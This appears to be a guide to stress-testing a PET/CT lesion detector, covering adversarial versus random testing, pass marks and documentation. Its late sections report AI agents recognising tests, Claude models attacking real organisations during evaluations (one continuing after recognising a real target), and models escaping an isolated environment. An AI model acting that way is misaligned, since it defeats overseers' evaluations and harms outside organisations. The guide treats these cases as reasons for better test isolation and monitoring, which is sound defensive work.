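A team that has written boundary scenarios and designed random and adversarial interventions usually has more tests than it can run. To choose among them, the team needs to know which failures each kind of test can reveal and which it is likely to miss.

### What each kind of test can show

| | Expert-set scenarios | Random interventions | Adversarial interventions |
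|---|---|---|---|
| What testers learn | Whether the system behaves as expected in a condition that experts worry about | How often the system fails under a stated distribution | Whether a failure exists within stated limits |
| What they can miss | Conditions that nobody on the team imagined | Very rare failures, and conditions missing from the distribution | Failures that the search was too weak to find |
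| What they can't conclude | An overall failure rate | How bad the worst case is | How often the failure would happen in practice |
| What the result depends on most | The knowledge of the experts | The realism of the distribution | The threat model and the strength of the search |

Suppose the lesion detector misses liver lesions only when a low dose, lowered arms and a PET/CT shift of more than 8 mm occur together, which happens in 1 of 50,000 scans (illustrative figures). Experts might write a scenario with the low dose and lowered arms but not think of the shift. A random test of 3,000 scans has only a 6% chance of including at least one with all three. If testers take some arms-down scans and search over dose and shift, they will probably find the problem, but they would need hospital records to learn how rare it is.

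### Why random changes rarely find the worst case

The gap between random and worst-case changes is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

The classifier gives one answer if the score $s$ is positive and another if it is negative. A change $\delta$ to the input moves the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Among changes of $L_2$ norm $\varepsilon$, those that point directly along or against the weights $w$ move the score furthest, by $\varepsilon\|w\|$.

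A random change has the same length but points in a random direction $v$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and the weights, it moves the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|\cos\theta$. To find the typical size of $\cos\theta$, rotate the axes so that the weights lie along the first one. Then $\cos\theta$ is simply $v_1$, the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square has the same average:

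$$\mathbb{E}[v_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}$$

The typical size of $v_1$ is the square root of this, so a random change typically moves the score $1/\sqrt{d}$ times as far as the worst change of the same length.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has $d = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values, and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. A random change to such an image therefore moves the score only about 1/388 as far as the worst change does.

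Making the random change larger doesn't help much at first. Suppose the worst-case change flips the answer at a length of $r$. A random change of length $10r$ flips it only if $\cos\theta$ is at least 0.1, which is about 39 times its typical size. A standard bound gives the probability of this:

$$P(\cos\theta \ge t) \le e^{-dt^2/2}$$

With $t = 0.1$, the bound is $e^{-752.6}$, or about $10^{-327}$, so no practical amount of random sampling would find the failure. The random change must be about $388r$ long to flip the answer even 16% of the time.

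How much a search for the worst change adds to random draws depends on how many values can change. A set of 300 random draws has a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 1% of possible changes. If only three values can change, that draw moves the score at least 98% as far as the worst change, so a search would add very little. With 150,528 values, a change at the edge of the worst 1% moves the score only 0.6% as far as the worst one.

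### Neural networks and structured noise

The decision boundary of a neural network is curved, so the calculation doesn't apply to it directly. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a similar rule holds if the boundary is flat enough. They measured flatness at the point where the boundary bends most, using the radius of the largest ball that can touch it there, on either side, without crossing it.

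To meet their condition for the 224 × 224 image, the radius would have to be more than 750,000 times the distance at which the worst-case change flips the answer. This is hard to check for a real network, but Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates were very accurate for leading networks of the time.

They also studied a mixture of random and worst-case changes, in which testers pick $m$ directions at random and then search for the worst combination of them. The smallest change that flips the answer is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the worst-case change. If testers can search only 1% of the directions, this factor is 10, compared with 388 for random sampling. Even a very restricted search can therefore find failures caused by much smaller changes than random sampling can.

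The $\sqrt{d}$ rule assumes that every direction is equally likely, so it can't be relied on for realistic interventions. For example, an error in scaling PET values makes all of them too high or too low together. This shifts the input in a single direction, which could be close to the worst one for a particular detector or have almost no effect.

The correlated noise in PET images doesn't follow the rule either. If the noise consists of $k$ independent patches, and a linear classifier gives equal weight to all the values within a patch, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{k}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For a lesion covered by four patches of noise, a typical random change would move the score half as far as the worst change.

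### What errors in noise reveal about the worst case

A random test can also give a rough idea of how close the nearest adversarial failure is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the linear case. If testers add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to every value, and the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error lies at this distance from the original image:

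$$\text{distance} = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% corresponds to −2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the nearest error is about 0.23 away. For a small image with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

Ford and colleagues then checked whether neural networks follow the formula. They looked for the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used projected gradient descent to find the nearest error they could. On the photo datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the linear prediction. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

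They also drew two-dimensional slices through the space of possible images. In the examples they describe, an error from random noise and an error from the search lay in the same connected region. A network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246, and a search aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, so a formula based on one type of mistake can badly underestimate the danger from others.

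A mathematical guarantee also applies to any classifier, however curved its boundary. If the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of noisy copies of an image wrong, at least half of the noisy copies are no farther from some misclassified input than the distance the formula gives. The guarantee doesn't cover the original image.

A good result in random noise is therefore weak evidence about the lesion detector's worst case. Under the linear formula, cutting the failure rate in noise from 1% to 0.1% moves the nearest failure only from $2.3\sigma$ to $3.1\sigma$ from the original scan. If the scan has a million values, a typical noisy copy is $1{,}000\sigma$ from the original.

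A bad result in noise is more informative than a good one. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A hospital could run the same easy check if a vendor claims that its detector resists adversarial changes.

The link between the two kinds of robustness has exceptions. Ford and colleagues found that a network for reading handwritten digits had become more robust to small adversarial changes but not to noise. Adversarial training also lowered a CIFAR-10 photograph classifier's accuracy under a severe change in contrast, from 85.7% to 55.3%. A developer who tested only small adversarial changes would have missed this drop.

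### The case against adversarial tests

Many systems have no attacker with both a motive and access to the input, and even a real attacker may have no use for tiny changes. Research on defences usually assumes, as well over fifty papers do, that the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make a change that nobody could notice, and didn't find a convincing one.

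A popular example of an adversarial attack was a stop sign with subtle alterations that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car needs to cope with missing signs anyway.

Attackers can also keep submitting ordinary, unmodified inputs until the system makes a mistake, as it eventually will. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed increased the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier and would also make the product worse for other users.

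A network that resists tiny changes to its input can still fail on other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues took a digit-reading network that was then the best at resisting small changes and drew a randomly placed line across each image. People could still read the digits, but fooling the network took a median of six attempts.

The argument is strong for the lesion detector. An attacker would need to gain something from a missed tumour, get access to the scan, and prefer a subtle change to deleting the detector's marks. But patients move, doses vary and staff mistype weights every week. A team with a limited budget could reasonably spend all of it testing for those problems.

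However, Gilmer and colleagues were criticising research that claimed to improve security, and they don't reject adversarial testing in general. They recommend studying realistic attacks, such as those by spammers, who can write whatever they like as long as it delivers the advertisement. Their criticism applies mainly to small changes in pixel values without a threat model, and much less to a search over doses and patient positions.

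### Replies to the case against

One reply is that an adversarial search can find weaknesses that accidents also expose. Gilmer and colleagues themselves accept that errors found this way "are still just errors" and worth removing if possible. Ford and colleagues report a failure that nobody had designed. A network trained on noisy photographs classified 57% of images correctly at the highest level of Gaussian noise, but only 10% when the images had also gone through JPEG compression, although people could hardly see the difference. The images were already very noisy, so this doesn't show that compression would have the same effect on clean ones.

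The reply has limits because the exact pattern a search finds will practically never arise by chance, as the figure of $10^{-327}$ shows. The pattern is only a clue that the model has a weakness nearby. Testers should check whether a realistic intervention, such as a lower dose or a different reconstruction setting, causes the same failure. If none does, the finding matters much less for a system without an attacker.

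Another reply is that attacks have no stable frequency to average over, since an attacker can repeat whatever works. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer and colleagues, argues similarly in a dissenting passage that the number of possible errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The one-step method behind the altered panda produces a single point in the space of possible images. Most undefended models misclassify that point, even though a random draw would essentially never hit it.

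Goodfellow also argues that developers should consider how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a version of the lesion detector that resists attacks misses 1 percentage point more lesions on ordinary scans and 30 points fewer on scans that someone has tampered with (illustrative figures). If $q$ is the share of scans with tampering, the resistant version misses fewer lesions overall only if:

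$$30q > 1 \times (1-q)$$

This gives $q > 1/31$, or about 3.2% of scans. Few hospitals would expect that much tampering, so the developer should probably keep the ordinary version. In a published comparison that Goodfellow cites, one such defence would be justified only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. These calculations treat every error as equally harmful, and an attacker's behaviour can change suddenly.

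The replies are a good reason to search over realistic conditions even when nobody would attack the system, but a weaker reason to change individual voxels. Changing voxels is essential if the threat model includes tampering, but is otherwise useful mainly as a diagnostic.

### Searching under boundary conditions

Teams often run adversarial searches on ordinary inputs, but a system may be easier to break when conditions are already difficult. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) tested this idea on models that predict whether borrowers will default.

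The study used the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, to divide loans from 2014 and 2015 into 166,027 from calm periods and 100,976 from periods of market stress. Baviskar trained a separate model on each group, then used projected gradient descent to alter 2,000 test loans per group, with the same perturbation budget for both.

| | Calm market | Market stress |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before the attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
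| AUC after the attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Fall in AUC | 0.0446 | 0.0877 |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 40.5 | 38.2 |
| Rise in expected loss per loan | 212.5% | 197.8% |

AUC fell 1.97 times as much under market stress as in the calm market, and Baviskar concludes that stress makes such models more vulnerable. But accuracy and expected loss got slightly worse in the calm market, so the conclusion depends on the choice of measure.

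The design has other problems. A perfect AUC is implausible for loan defaults and may mean that the data included information from after borrowers defaulted or repaid. Because each period had its own model, the difference could come from the models rather than the market. The search may also have been weak. The models consist of decision trees, whose output changes in steps. Baviskar estimated the gradient from changes of 0.0001, which will often be too small to reach the next step.

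The idea is still worth using with a better design. The lesion detector's team could run the same search on one trained version, using matched scans at the ordinary dose and at half the counts. If a much smaller change causes a miss at half the counts, the team would know that two problems it had tested separately can make each other worse.

### A four-part proposal for particle therapy

Particle therapy treats tumours with beams of protons or heavier particles that stop at a chosen depth. According to *Fluoroscopy-Guided Motion Management in Particle Therapy* (Li, Furutani and Beltran, 2026), a 1 cm change in depth alters the dose by about 3% in ordinary X-ray treatment, but by up to 90% near the end of a proton beam's path. Lung tumours can move by up to 3 cm as the patient breathes.

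AI software could follow the tumour on live X-ray images, without the metal markers that physicians currently implant. Li and colleagues propose that any stress test of such software should cover at least four areas:

| Area | What testers change or examine | Possible counterpart for the lesion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Starting position, rotation, scale and shifts of the image | Shifts between the PET and CT images |
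| Image quality | Lower exposure, noise, scatter, metal implants, and equipment absent from the training data | Fewer counts, or another manufacturer's scanner |
| Adversarial robustness | Worst-case changes within a budget, and realistic distractors such as ribs or surgical clips | A search over voxels, and inflamed tissue that resembles a tumour |
| Explanations | Whether the image regions that seem to drive the output are stable, match how the model really decides, and make sense to clinicians | Whether the detector relies on the lesion or on something irrelevant nearby |

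The review gives a good reason for testing geometric changes beyond the training range. Networks trained to align images with shifts of up to 10 pixels often make large errors when the shift is 15 pixels. A test set with the same 10-pixel limit wouldn't reveal this.

The proposal lists areas to cover but doesn't say how to select the tests within them. For example, a team could choose a shift using expert knowledge, draw it at random or search for the worst one. The proposal also has no pass marks yet, and Li and colleagues expect the community to set them in future standards. They don't report trying the four-part test on a system, so the proposal is best used as a checklist for finding gaps in a test plan.

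### A risk-based framework for language models

If the lesion detector also includes a language model that reads referral letters, image tests won't cover the language model's main risks. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) divides these risks into six categories and assigns tests to each. The framework draws on experience with an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software.

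| Risk | Test | Possible failure in the letter reader |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with reference answers from experts | It reports melanoma when the letter says lymphoma |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the model should refuse | It recommends a treatment |
| Privacy and security | Invented patient details planted in the test data | It reveals another patient's name |
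| Bias | Pairs of inputs that differ only in a personal characteristic | It leaves out more information for older patients |
| Instability after changes | A fixed set of tests, repeated after every update | It stops recognising an abbreviation |
| Attacks and misuse | Red teaming | It obeys an instruction hidden in the letter |

The amount of testing depends on the possible harm. A feature that influences clinical work needs extensive tests, while one that only rephrases the user manual could start with a few tests and monitoring. The same applies to updates. Switching to a different language model might require the full set of tests and a new red-team exercise, but a small change to the instructions might need only part of the set.

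Zhou also recommends turning successful red-team attacks into permanent tests. The framework sets no thresholds, and Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated it across several organisations. It can help a team decide what to test, but there is no evidence yet that teams who use it have fewer incidents.

### A decision table

A team can compare its possible tests by asking five questions:

| Question | If yes | If no |
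|---|---|---|
| Can someone who would benefit from a failure influence the input? | Search within that person's likely capabilities | Search over realistic conditions, and treat pixel-level changes as optional |
| Could a single failure cause serious harm? | Write expert scenarios and search for the worst case, even if the average failure rate is low | Random tests and a few scenarios may be enough |
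| Does the team or assessor need a failure rate? | Draw random cases in realistic proportions | Use scenarios to check specific safeguards |
| Can thousands of input values change independently? | Don't rely on random draws to find the worst case | Use a grid or random draws, which can come close to the worst case |
| Is each run expensive? | Start with the most harmful scenarios, and use a search that learns from earlier runs | Run all three kinds of test |

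The answers can conflict, as when a failure could kill someone but each run is expensive. In that case, the team shouldn't drop the test just to save money. It could run fewer, better-chosen cases, or restrict the system's use to conditions it can afford to test.

### Choosing tests for the lesion detector

For the lesion detector, the answers differ between its two inputs. Few people can alter a scan on its way from the scanner to the detector, and hardly any of them would benefit from a missed tumour. But anyone who writes a referral letter can influence the language model. A reasonable selection might look like this:

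| Test | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios for lowered arms, a full bladder and a mistyped weight | Include | A missed lesion could lead to the wrong treatment, and ordinary test sets contain few such cases |
| Random dose reductions and PET/CT shifts | Include | The assessor will want a failure rate, and hospital records can supply the proportions |
| Search over dose, rotation and shift | Include | With so few settings, the search is cheap and may reveal a dangerous combination |
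| White-box search over voxels | Run on a small set of scans for each major version | Nobody is likely to attack, but the developer has full access and may discover a wider weakness |
| Black-box tampering with scans | Omit while scans stay on a secure hospital network | The threat model has no attacker with a motive and access |
| Red teaming of the letter reader | Include | People outside the hospital write the letters |

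The dimension of the scans also matters. If, for example, the PET and CT images have 12 million voxels each, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 4,900. A team can't learn much about worst-case tampering from adding random noise to each voxel.

A team can omit a test without weakening its case if it has a specific reason and evidence to support it. One possible reason is that the condition cannot reach the detector. For example, tests may show that the software reliably rejects scans of children. Another is that a harsher test already covers the same failure. A detector that finds faint lesions at 50% of the ordinary counts may not need a separate test at 75%, provided the team shows that performance falls steadily as the counts decrease.

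To justify omitting the tampering test, the team should list everyone who can alter a scan before the detector reads it, explain what each could gain, and document the network's security. In a Chinese submission, this evidence could support an argument that the adversarial test isn't "applicable".

Other reasons are much weaker. A team that has never seen an attack may have missed one. Even if random noise caused no failures, a search could still find some, as the $\sqrt{d}$ calculation shows. If a test takes too many resources, the team has reason to look for one that takes fewer, but the risk is no smaller.

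The team should also record which changes would make it reconsider leaving out a test. For instance, if the hospital starts sending its scans through an outside cloud service, more people will be able to alter them, and the argument for omitting the tampering test will no longer hold.

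## Setting pass marks and acting on the results

After choosing its tests and before running any of them, the team should decide what result would be good enough in each one and what it will do if the detector falls short.

### Fixing the expected behaviour

For scans inside the operational domain, the detector should usually mark the lesions that experts marked. It should often abstain on scans outside that domain or hand them to a physician.

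A handover needs two pass marks, because a detector that hands over every scan would catch all the children's scans but be useless. The team might require it to hand over at least 95% of children's scans and at most 2% of adults' scans (illustrative figures). A pass mark for sensitivity, the share of lesions that the detector finds, similarly needs a limit on false detections, because otherwise a detector could pass by marking everything.

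The reference answers used to score a system can themselves be uncertain. In *An AI-Based Solution for Denoising Fast-Acquisition [18F]FDG PET*, readers found 125 suspected lesions in a set of ordinary scans and 111 when they read the same images again. Measured against the first reading, the second had a sensitivity of 0.80. Faster scans denoised by AI software had a sensitivity of 0.70 against the first reading and 0.77 against the second, so the choice of reference changed the result by 0.07. The team should therefore decide in advance who marks the lesions and how to settle disagreements.

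Testers can avoid some of this uncertainty by inserting artificial lesions into real scans, because they then know exactly where the lesions are. *Insertion of synthetic lesions on patient data* compares two PET systems using up to 15 artificial lesions per examination. The researchers calculated that they needed 58 lesions in each of two body-mass groups. This method also helps when a hospital has few suitable scans of heavy patients, provided the artificial lesions look real.

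### Metamorphic checks

Sometimes nobody knows the correct answer, for example when a hospital has thousands of scans that no expert has marked. Testers can still check whether related inputs give consistently related outputs, which is called metamorphic testing. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), three computer scientists proposed this approach in 1998. Once testers have defined a relation, they can apply it to any number of unmarked inputs.

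Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, tried it on three models that predict heart disease. Let $f(x)$ be the prediction for a patient, $f(x')$ the prediction after a change to the patient's record, and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. In a monotone relation, a change that should raise the risk must not lower the prediction:

$$f(x') \ge f(x) - \varepsilon$$

In an invariance relation, an irrelevant change must leave the prediction almost the same:

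$$|f(x') - f(x)| < \varepsilon$$

For the lesion detector, $f(x)$ could be the score of one lesion. If testers make only that lesion brighter, its score shouldn't fall. If they shift the PET and CT images together by one voxel, the score should hardly change. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) suggests adding an independent region to a medical image and comparing the outputs. For instance, adding an artificial lesion to the lung shouldn't make the detector's mark in the liver disappear.

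Wu and colleagues tested their models on 61 patients. The models ranked patients well, with an AUC between 0.849 and 0.900. But when the testers increased ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical signal that should indicate higher risk, the predictions fell by more than the tolerance for 77% to 87% of patients.

Reversed labels may explain this. Wu and colleagues report that 54.5% of the patients in their data had heart disease, whereas the original dataset records it in 139 of 303, or about 46%. If their copy had the labels reversed, the models were predicting good health, and the prediction should fall. AUC can't reveal this mistake because the training and test data have the same reversed labels, but the metamorphic check would have exposed it.

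The relation can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues expected predictions to stay the same when they swapped a patient's sex, although sex is a risk factor for heart disease. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the relations. A team should have its experts review them, and should check the data before blaming the model.

Testers can also gradually increase the size of a change to find where the relation stops holding. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) points out that this helps show the boundaries within which a system works. But a detector that never marks anything satisfies all three relations suggested for the lesion detector, so metamorphic checks can't replace tests with known answers.

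### Floors, drops and human benchmarks

An absolute floor, such as a sensitivity of at least 85%, gives every group of patients the same minimum protection. The team should set a higher floor where a miss would do more harm. It has to choose the floor before testing, because otherwise it could pick a number just below the result.

A limit on the drop from normal performance isolates the effect of a condition. Used alone, it favours weak detectors, since one that falls from 60% to 58% passes easily. The team should fix both the limit and the baseline in advance, or it could later choose whichever normal result makes the drop look smallest.

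A human benchmark compares the detector with physicians. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) ask whether the benchmark should be the average physician or the best one. They suggest that a system that replaces a specialist's check should outperform specialists, while one that only adds to existing care may not have to. A team that chose its benchmark after testing could pick the weakest physician.

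The physicians also need to read scans made under the same conditions. In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, a study of CT scans, readers detected 83.0% of lesions at the standard dose, 65.2% at a medium dose and 58.9% at a low dose. A detector that finds 62% at the low dose would beat these readers, but it would still miss more than a third of the lesions. For decision support, the most useful comparison is between physicians working with and without the detector.

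A result close to the pass mark may be due to chance. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three verdicts. A system passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the right side of the pass mark, and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the team needs more cases.

### Results for the lesion detector

Suppose the developer wants to claim that the detector works for all adults at doses down to 80% of the standard. The team sets a floor of 85% and allows a drop of at most 8 points at the reduced dose. It then tests 200 lesions, each from a different patient, under each condition. (All these figures and the results below are illustrative.)

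| Condition | Lesions found | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dose | 188 of 200 | 94% | 91–97% | Pass |
| Reduced dose, patients under 100 kg | 182 of 200 | 91% | 87–95% | Pass |
| Reduced dose, patients of 100 kg or more | 156 of 200 | 78% | 72–84% | Fail |
| Worst-case change to the voxels | 24 of 200 | 12% | Not a failure rate | Depends on the threat model |

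The margin for the 78% result is about 6 points:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{200}} \approx 0.057$$

The interval therefore ends just below the floor. If the 200 lesions had come from 50 patients, with a correlation of 0.3 between results within each patient, the margin would be about 8 points. The interval would then reach 86%, making the verdict inconclusive.

The average of the four figures is about 69%, which doesn't describe any patient or hospital. It gives the worst-case search, which deliberately looked for failures, the same weight as ordinary scans. A new version that scored 40% in the search but only 60% in heavy patients would raise the average to 71%, even though it would miss far more lesions in real patients. Weighting the first three results by how often each condition occurs would give a meaningful overall sensitivity, but it could still hide the problem in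 heavy patients.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found a similar contrast in 99,492 hospital records of people with diabetes. Changing how the data were encoded barely affected their model, but its AUC differed by 0.262 between subgroups. The good score on the encoding test couldn't make up for that gap.

### What each result supports

The 94% result supports accepting the detector at the ordinary dose, if the detector also meets the limit on false detections. The result doesn't show that the detector works for heavy patients at that dose, because the team didn't score them separately.

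The 91% result supports accepting the reduced dose for patients under 100 kg, provided the drop in detection is also small enough. Suppose the team simulated the reduced dose on the same 200 scans, and the detector missed ten lesions it had previously found but found four it had previously missed. The drop is 3 points, with an interval from about −1 to 7, which is within the limit of 8. With two separate groups of patients, the interval would have reached just over 8, making the result inconclusive.

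With a result of 78%, the team cannot make the claim for all adults. The simplest response is to narrow the domain to exclude reduced-dose scans of patients who weigh 100 kg or more. The software could read the dose and weight from the scan file and send these scans to a physician. The team would have to test this safeguard too, since a mistyped weight could let an excluded scan through.

*18F-FDG dose reduction using deep learning-based PET reconstruction* (Akita, Takauchi and colleagues, 2025), a hospital study, examined whether AI reconstruction would allow lower FDG doses. The researchers accepted an image if readers saw at most one false lesion in the liver, and required at least 80% of images in each weight group to be acceptable. At 3.00–3.99 MBq/kg, 21 of 25 patients under 75 kg had acceptable images, but none of the five heavier patients did. The researchers recommended the lower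 dose only for patients under 75 kg.

The failure in heavier patients is convincing despite the small number of images. If 80% of such images were really acceptable, the chance of five unacceptable ones in a row would be only about 1 in 3,000. The result for lighter patients, with 21 of 25 images acceptable, is less certain. Its interval is about 65% to 94%, which would be inconclusive under the three-verdict rule. The choice of measure also mattered. The AI-reconstructed images had a better signal-to-noise ratio than standard-dose images made with conventional software, even at doses that failed the test for false lesions.

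Retraining the lesion detector on more scans of heavy patients might solve the problem without narrowing the domain. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUC on outside data rose from only 0.60 to 0.75 after local refitting. But after retraining the detector, the team would have to repeat the other tests too.

The team could also add a check, such as a second physician who reads these scans without seeing the detector's marks. Under EU law, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and add controls where appropriate for risks they can't eliminate. A warning in the manual would therefore be a weak response if the software could recognise the scans itself. If no safeguard works, the team should not approve the reduced dose for these patients.

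The 12% result means the search made the detector miss 176 of 200 lesions, and a stronger search might find more failures. Such failures are not unusual in models with good ordinary scores. Mercolli and colleagues' model for outlining the liver on CT scans reached a Dice score of 0.857, but a one-step search produced a barely visible change that clearly damaged the outline.

The 12% is a reason to refuse the detector only if someone with a motive can alter the scans or realistic changes cause the same misses. If scans pass through an outside service, the team should add a digital signature that reveals tampering, and refuse that use until the signature works. If the 12% had instead come from a search over ordinary doses and patient positions, hospitals could meet those conditions by accident, so the team should refuse release until it has fixed the problem or excluded those conditions.

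### When the testing goes wrong

A stress set loses its value if the developer trains on it. If the developer adds the 44 missed lesions in heavy patients to the training data and repeats the test, the score may rise because the detector has memorised those scans. The same can happen if other scans of those patients end up in the training data, so the team should keep all of a patient's scans in the same set.

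Developers can also contaminate a test without training on it. If they try one version after another on the same scans and keep the one that passes, that pass is more likely to be due to luck. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) considers a procedure that tests a second option on the same cases when the first one fails. With a 5% error limit for each test, the chance of wrongly approving at least one option can reach 10%. With ten independent attempts, it would be about 40%. The team should keep a sealed test set for the final decision and record each use of it.

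Changing a pass mark afterwards is equally misleading. If the team lowered its floor from 85% to 80%, the result for heavy patients would change from a failure to inconclusive. At 70%, it would become a pass, although the detector would be no better. If the original floor was a mistake, the team should report the verdict under both floors, explain the change and test again on new scans.

The team can also raise sensitivity by lowering the score at which the detector marks a lesion, but this usually produces more false detections. It also changes the system rather than the pass mark, so the team would have to repeat every test with the new setting.

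Dropping scenarios has a similar effect. If a detector passes 17 of 20 scenarios, removing the three failures raises its pass rate from 85% to 100%. Sometimes a scenario does turn out to be impossible, for example because the simulated noise is wrong. Someone who hasn't seen the result should decide whether to remove that scenario, and should apply the same rule to scenarios that the detector passed.

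### Agents that recognise tests

If the developer adds a language-model agent that reads referral letters, the agent may behave differently in a test than in the hospital. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 language models to judge whether records of conversations and computer tasks came from tests or real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each closed-source family the newest model did best. The experiment did not measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test.

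*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal signals distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results seemed unreliable.

The effect on behaviour may be small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which openly mentioning a test had little effect on what models did. A team should still make its test letters resemble real ones, including their layout and typing errors, and compare the test results with the agent's later behaviour in the hospital.

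### Checking isolation first

An agent can also cause harm during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs, in six of which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside test supplier had left the connection open.

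In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The model broke into the real company's systems and reached a database containing several hundred rows. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the activity.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, but one model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed another breach just over a week earlier, in which models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated environment and break into the AI platform Hugging Face. Correct configuration is therefore necessary but may not be enough.

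Before the first run, testers should try to reach outside systems by every route available to the agent and confirm that each attempt fails. They should tell the agent which systems it may use, monitor the logs live and be able to stop the run. For the letter reader, they should also use invented patients and passwords that don't work anywhere else.

### What an assessor should find in the file

Teams often don't record the reasons behind a decision. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), a case study of a public-sector machine-learning project, found no shared numerical threshold for accepting the system. The team had formalised none of its 17 success criteria and kept little record of what decided acceptance.

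In the EU, the file has to cover more than the test reports. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page also lists accuracy for specific groups of people, an explanation of why the metrics suit the system, and a plan for monitoring it after release. It doesn't explicitly mention rejected scenarios, but unless the file records them, an assessor can't tell whether the team dismissed a hazard or never considered it.

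| In the file | What the assessor should check |
|---|---|
| System version and operational domain | The team tested the version it wants to release, under the conditions it promises |
| Scenarios and expected behaviour | Each scenario has a reason, and the expected behaviour was fixed before the test |
| Random and adversarial interventions | The file gives the distributions and seeds, the threat model, the budget and evidence that the search was strong |
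| Pass marks | Each has a reason and a date earlier than the first result |
| Test data | No patient appears in both training and test data, and the file records every use of the sealed set |
| Results | The file includes failures, inconclusive results, sample sizes and results for each group |
| Rejected and dropped scenarios | The file names who decided, when and why, and says whether that person had seen the result |
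| Changes to the plan | The file shows the results before and after each change |
| Isolation checks for agents | Testers confirmed isolation before the first run and kept the logs |
| Decisions | Each result led to a stated action, and a named person accepted the remaining risk |

Hospitals also need part of this file. Mercolli and colleagues want vendors to share their threat model and robustness tests, and would like users to see the risk evaluations behind a device's regulatory approval.

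### When to test again

Before releasing the detector, the team should write down what will trigger a retest. Any retraining should trigger the full set of stress tests, even if the training data are identical. A change to the reconstruction software or the tracer dose should trigger at least the image-quality tests.

Changes outside the developer's control count as well. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested a heart disease model on data from a US health survey in a year when the survey dropped its questions on blood pressure and cholesterol. In the worst case, a change in the decision threshold altered 64.2% of the model's decisions, the highest share in any of their datasets. A hospital that stops recording body weight in its scan files could cause similar trouble for the lesion detector.

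If the hospital starts using the detector to decide which scans a physician reads first, the team has to review the pass marks as well as the results, because a missed lesion could now delay a diagnosis. The team should also revisit the threat model when a new kind of attack appears.

Some triggers can be numerical. If the detector normally hands over 2% of adult scans, the team might investigate when the share exceeds 4% over 1,000 scans (illustrative figures). After a serious missed lesion, the team should start a review immediately, without waiting for enough cases to calculate a rate.
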